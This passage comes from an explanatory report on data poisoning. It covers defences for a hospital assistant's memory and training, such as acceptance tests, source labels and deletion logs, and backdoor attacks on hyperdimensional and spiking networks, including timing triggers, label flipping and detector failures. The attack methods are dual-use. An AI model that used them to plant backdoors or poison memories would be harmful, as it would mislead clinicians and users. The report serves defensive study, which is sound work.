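The hospital could also hold back new feedback for a week, train a candidate model on it, and release the model only if it still answers a fixed set of questions correctly. The set would have to cover facts an attacker is likely to target, such as maximum doses, because a poisoned model can still do well on general knowledge questions. In Hillel and colleagues' test with direct access to the training data, the poisoned model scored 62.9 percent on a general knowledge benchmark, compared with 63.2 percent before poisoning.

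The hospital should compare each candidate with a fixed older version, because if each update may score one point lower than the last, ten updates can lose ten points. The delay also applies to honest corrections. When a guideline changes, somebody has to update the expected answer first, or the test will block the model that has learned the new dose.

### Screening memories and labelling their source

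Filters that read each new memory can catch suspicious instructions, but a false memory may contain little that they can detect. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) added 360 plainly worded false statements to a memory store, such as the wrong number of a user's playlists. These statements made up 1.2 percent of the entries and cut the accuracy of answers from 85 to 30 percent. The screening software rejected none of them. Karunanidhi works for the company that makes the software, so this unfavorable result is more credible.

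Asking a language model to judge new entries has similar problems. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026), a model gave 54 poisoned entries perfect trust scores. Dong and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o could detect their attack. With a prompt written for the patient-swapping attack, it flagged 131 of 135 malicious queries in that test but none of the 135 in the shopping test. With a general prompt, it flagged 123 of the 135 malicious patient queries, but also 34 of 50 harmless ones.

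A label recording a memory's source doesn't depend on how convincing the text is. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) gives each entry the lower of two scores, one for its source and one for its content, so confident wording can't make up for an unreliable source. In *Forget to Improve* (2026), a source check cut the success rate of injected instructions from above 60 percent to about 3 percent, but the check was less effective when origins were forged.

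Karunanidhi's tests show how hard it is to decide how much a label should count. The system ranks memories by

score = w_s · similarity + w_t · trust

plus some smaller terms, and a trusted source gets 0.7 more trust than an untrusted one. A false memory from an untrusted source therefore outranks a genuine one if it is more similar to the question by at least

0.7 · w_t / w_s

With the product's original weights (w_t = 0.15, w_s = 0.60), this margin was 0.175. The false statements copied the wording of the questions and were 0.32 more similar, so the label made no measurable difference. Raising w_t to 0.35 and lowering w_s to 0.45 widened the margin to 0.544, and accuracy recovered from 30 to 47.5 percent. But when Karunanidhi labelled the genuine evidence as untrusted and added no poison, the same weights cut accuracy from 86 to 4 percent, so an assistant with this setting could hardly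 learn anything from outside sources. Karunanidhi suggests limiting how many of the retrieved memories may come from untrusted sources, but hasn't built this.

Source labels can also fail with "Summarize with AI" buttons. Clicking one sends the company's text as the user's own message, so a simple label would mark it as trusted.

In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) measured the side effects of four memory defences when nobody is attacking. None reduced accuracy detectably, although the tests could have missed a loss of a few points. A check on retrieved memories withheld at least one memory from 14.9 percent of questions, and a reviewer judged only 2 of 50 sampled removals justified. The source check appeared harmless, but it never had anything to block because the test conversations had no source labels and the software treated every message as the user's.

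### Review and deletion

Microsoft advises people to look through their assistant's saved memories and delete any they don't recognise. This works for a short list of preferences. A clinician would probably notice an instruction to trust an unfamiliar drug company, but might not notice that a note has the wrong year for a sepsis protocol. If the assistant asked for approval before saving each note, the clinician would catch more errors, but the assistant couldn't save anything until the clinician answered. If an agent saved a record after every task, few people would keep reading the requests.

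Deleting a false memory takes effect immediately, but an agent that acts on one often writes a new record of what it did. With the optimised instructions in A-MEM, 63 percent of the later sessions that retrieved poison retrieved at least one of these newer records. In 13 percent, the newer records were the only poison retrieved, so deleting the original entry wouldn't have helped.

The hospital therefore needs a log of which memories the agent read when it wrote each new one. Staff could then delete a false entry and everything that came from it, though this would also remove some accurate records. Without such a log, the safest choice is to clear the whole memory, and the agent has to learn every clinician's preferences again.

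## Are brain-inspired computing systems open to the same attacks?

Brain-inspired systems, also called "cognitive computing", work quite differently from the hospital assistant. But many of them still learn from labelled examples, so an attacker who controls some of those examples can poison the system. Researchers have tested this on two designs, hyperdimensional computing and spiking neural networks, in experiments on small standard datasets, not on deployed systems.

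### Adding up long vectors

Hyperdimensional computing turns each input into a vector, a list of perhaps 10,000 numbers. Yu, Zhou and colleagues explain in *Lightning Talk* that training adds together the vectors of each class, and the system then assigns a new input to the class whose total is most similar to the input's vector. One pass through the data is enough for training, which suits small, low-power devices.

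Suppose the hospital built its urgency classifier this way. To keep the arithmetic simple, let ten routine messages all have the vector r and ten urgent ones all have the vector u. Similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular vectors. Two random vectors of this length have a similarity very close to 0, so assume the similarity between r and u is exactly 0. A new message has a similarity of 0.5 to r and 0.6 to u, so the classifier rates it urgent.

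A dishonest labeller now relabels two of the urgent messages as routine. The urgent total shrinks from 10u to 8u but still points the same way, so its similarity to the new message stays at 0.6. The routine total becomes 10r + 2u, and its similarity to the new message rises from 0.5 to

(10 · 0.5 + 2 · 0.6) / √(10² + 2²) = 6.2 / 10.2 ≈ 0.61

The classifier now classifies the message as routine. In this example, the number of false labels needed grows with the data, whereas the number of documents needed to backdoor a language model stayed nearly constant. With 1,000 genuine routine messages, the labeller would need 184 false labels.

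Because training is only addition, an attacker can work out the effect of a false label without training a new model. *PoisonHD*, a 2022 paper by Wang and Jiao, used the model's internal structure to make label flipping more damaging. Wang and Jiao believed it was the first paper on poisoning these systems. Yu and colleagues describe the method as choosing which labels to flip by confidence, meaning how clearly the model assigns an example to a class. On three datasets, the method lowered accuracy significantly more than random flips did.

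Wang and Jiao also built a sanitisation method that uses hyperdimensional computing to filter out suspect training examples, and it recovered much of the lost accuracy. In the hospital's case, the two relabelled messages would be easy to find, since each has a similarity of 1 to the urgent total and 0.2 to the routine one. Clean-label poison would probably still pass the filter. But repair is unusually simple if the system trained in a single pass, because subtracting a false example's vector from the total removes its influence completely.

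### Random errors and chosen errors

Hyperdimensional computing has a reputation for tolerating faulty hardware. *Learning from Hypervectors* (2023) attributes this tolerance to its long vectors, in which no single position is critical. In an ordinary binary number, by contrast, one faulty bit can reverse the sign or change the most significant digit.

That tolerance doesn't extend to errors an attacker chooses. Suppose every entry in the vectors is +1 or −1, and faults reverse 3,000 of the new message's 10,000 entries at random. On average, its similarity to u falls from 0.6 to 0.24 and its similarity to r from 0.5 to 0.20. The message is still closer to u on average, so the answer would change only about once in a thousand times. An attacker who could pick the entries would need to reverse just 251, because reversing an entry where the message agrees with u and disagrees with r moves it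 away from u and towards r.

The same is true of false labels. If someone accidentally swapped the labels of two urgent and two routine messages, the new message would have a similarity of 0.70 to the urgent total and 0.63 to the routine one, so it would still count as urgent, even though two mistakes in the same direction are enough to do harm.

*HDTest* (2021) showed that negligible, deliberate changes to inputs can mislead hyperdimensional computing systems. It generated about 400 misleading images of handwritten digits a minute on an ordinary computer. This is evasion, not poisoning, but it exploits the same difference between random and chosen errors. The systems' tolerance of hardware faults also has limits. In *Robust Hyperdimensional Computing Against Cyber Attacks and Hardware Errors*, Ma, Zhang and Jiao (2023) report that, like deep networks, these systems are vulnerable to both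 cyber attacks and hardware errors.

### Computing with pulses

In a spiking neural network, units communicate through brief pulses. Each unit has a voltage that rises when pulses arrive and leaks away in between:

voltage = leak · previous voltage + weighted sum of incoming pulses

When the voltage reaches a threshold, the unit sends a pulse of its own and its voltage drops. Suppose the leak halves the voltage at each step, each pulse adds 0.7, and the threshold is 1. If two pulses arrive in successive steps, the voltage goes from 0.7 to 0.35 + 0.7 = 1.05, and the unit fires. If there is an empty step between them, the voltage reaches only 0.175 + 0.7 = 0.875, and the unit doesn't fire. Only the timing of the pulses differs, so a network of such units can learn to respond to timing alone, and an attacker can use timing as a trigger.

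Many spiking networks process data from event cameras, which record only changes in brightness instead of complete pictures. Each change, or event, has a position, a time and a direction (brighter or darker). Researchers usually group these events into a short series of frames. A trigger can be a shape in the frames, like the sticky note in BadNets, or a change in the frames' speed or order.

### Triggers with a shape

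Abad, Ersoy and colleagues (2023), in *Sneaky Spikes*, considered a client who pays an outside company to train a spiking network. The company adds a trigger to 0.1 to 10 percent of the training recordings and changes their labels. The recordings showed handwritten digits (N-MNIST), small pictures of objects (CIFAR10-DVS), hand gestures (DVS128-Gesture) and objects from 101 categories (N-Caltech101).

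The simplest triggers were squares that stayed still or moved across the frames. On CIFAR10-DVS, a still square covering a tenth of the image worked every time when 10 percent of the data was poisoned. When only 1 percent was poisoned, small squares failed on the gesture data, but one covering 30 percent of the image succeeded 99 percent of the time. A third version set the square's position and colour automatically. The fourth used a second network, trained alongside the network under attack, to produce a different faint disturbance for every frame of every recording.

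The team showed 25 people sets of four recordings and asked them to pick the altered one. On average, 50.6 percent found the still square and 73.3 percent found the moving one. One of the 25 found the faint disturbance at a low setting, whereas guessing would have produced about six correct answers. At ten times that strength, 96 percent found it.

Jin, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning-based Backdoor Attack Framework against Supervised Learning Rules*, tested larger networks trained in three ways: directly, by converting an ordinary trained network, and by converting one and training it further. With 1 percent of the training data poisoned, attacks on directly trained networks could succeed more than 90 percent of the time. Networks that were converted and trained further were somewhat more resistant, but attacks on them still succeeded nearly 90 percent of the time with 10 percent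 of the data poisoned.

Spiking networks were no harder to attack than conventional ones. At a 10 percent poisoning rate on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, the attack succeeded 97.6 percent of the time on one spiking design and 97.4 percent on its conventional equivalent. For a second design, the figures were 99.97 percent for the spiking version and 98.3 percent for the conventional one.

Conversion matters because a developer may start from a network that somebody else trained. When at least 6 percent of the original network's training data was poisoned, the converted network kept more than 90 percent of the backdoor's success rate. The developer in these tests also used poisoned data to calibrate the conversion. Calibrating with clean data instead cut the average share of the success rate that survived from 92 to 24 percent.

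### Triggers made of timing

A square adds events to a recording, so a defender might notice it by counting them. Miah, Vu and Bi (2026), in *T-Backdoor*, avoid this by rearranging the frames that are already there. They use three triggers:

- *Rate* plays the recording faster or slower.
- *Latency* delays it. With ten frames, a delay of one repeats the first frame and drops the last.
- *Jitter* swaps frames. A single swap exchanges the first and the sixth, which leaves the total number of events unchanged.

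The table gives attack success rates in percent on CIFAR10-DVS. Accuracy on clean recordings stayed between 69 and 72 percent, compared with 71 percent for an unpoisoned network.

| Poisoning rate | Rate | Latency (one frame) | Jitter (one swap) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100.0 | 75.7 | 52.2 |
| 2% | 100.0 | 98.5 | 87.9 |
| 5% | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.7 |
| 10% | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 |

The results in the rate column are less impressive than they look. The team slowed these recordings to a tenth of their speed, which under the paper's formula turns a ten-frame recording into its first frame repeated ten times. A check for frozen recordings would easily find this. The single swap is much harder to notice but needs more poisoned data.

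The attacker also has to change the timing of later inputs, which probably requires access to the camera or the software that processes its recordings. A one-frame lag could also occur by accident and activate a latency backdoor. Shape triggers may be easier to use in practice. Miah and colleagues cite a study in which LED light recorded by a real event camera served as the trigger.

### Changing the units instead of the data

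The same team's other attack, *BadSNN* (Miah, Vu and Bi, 2026), leaves the training recordings and labels unchanged, so a sanitisation filter would not detect it. The attacker controls training and sometimes raises the units' firing threshold, for example from 1.0 to 1.5, while the network learns examples of one chosen class. The network comes to associate abnormal pulse activity with that class. To activate the backdoor later, the attacker must still alter an input so that it produces abnormal activity. This is closer to a dishonest supplier tampering with a model than to data poisoning.

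The attacker also sets the finished network's threshold, and must balance attack success against accuracy. On CIFAR-10 images, where an unpoisoned network was 91 percent accurate, a threshold of 1.10 gave 87 percent accuracy and an attack success rate of 83 percent. A threshold of 1.15 raised the success rate to 95 percent but lowered accuracy to 51 percent, which any acceptance test would reveal. The team expects the attack to be less effective at the normal threshold, so a customer could try restoring that setting.

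BadSNN also works well on fewer datasets than the timing triggers do. In the T-Backdoor paper's comparison, it succeeded every time on the digit recordings but only 8.4 percent of the time on CIFAR10-DVS and 0.4 percent on N-Caltech101.

### Do the usual detectors work?

Detectors designed for ordinary networks carry over poorly. The table summarises the two sets of tests on event recordings.

| Detector | Abad and colleagues | Miah and colleagues |
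|---|---|---|
| STRIP | Clean and triggered inputs often looked alike, and sometimes the clean ones looked more suspicious | Found the still square easily, but not the timing triggers |
| Spectral signatures | Attack success hardly changed | Not tested |
| ABS | Flagged clean networks too | Not tested |
| Neural Cleanse | Not tested | Mostly worked on digits, missed two of four attacks on CIFAR10-DVS and all four on N-Caltech101 |

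ABS probably failed because it relies on the activation functions of ordinary networks, which spiking units don't have. Neural Cleanse looks for a small patch, not a change in timing. The two teams disagree about whether STRIP can detect a still square. They divided their recordings into different numbers of frames (16 and mainly 10), so the result may depend on such details.

A detector designed for spiking networks, which examines the voltages in the last layer, did little better. It caught most of the attacks on CIFAR10-DVS but only three on the digits and none on N-Caltech101.

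Attempts to repair backdoored networks have had mixed results. Jin and colleagues retrained them on clean data, which lowered attack success by an average of 33 percentage points for one design and 14 for another. Abad and colleagues also found that clean retraining often helped. But in the T-Backdoor tests, 47 of 63 combinations of timing trigger, dataset and repair method left the attack success rate above 90 percent. The defenders in those tests had only 100 or 500 clean recordings, which may explain part of the difference.

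An attacker who expects a particular repair can also prepare for it. *Fine-pruning* removes suspect units, usually from one late layer, and then retrains the network. Abad and colleagues froze that layer while planting a backdoor in the gesture network, so the backdoor had to form in other layers. The backdoor's success rate was 79 percent before fine-pruning and 89 percent afterwards.

Miah and colleagues suggest looking at which units fire. On the two harder datasets, about two thirds of the pulses differed between a clean recording and its triggered version. But a defender who receives a triggered recording doesn't have the clean one to compare it with, and an unpoisoned network might also respond differently to rearranged frames. It may be more practical to replay known clean recordings with delays, changes of speed and swapped frames, and check whether the answers converge on one class.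 A defender could try all 45 single swaps of ten frames, but the search would quickly get much longer with combinations of swaps.
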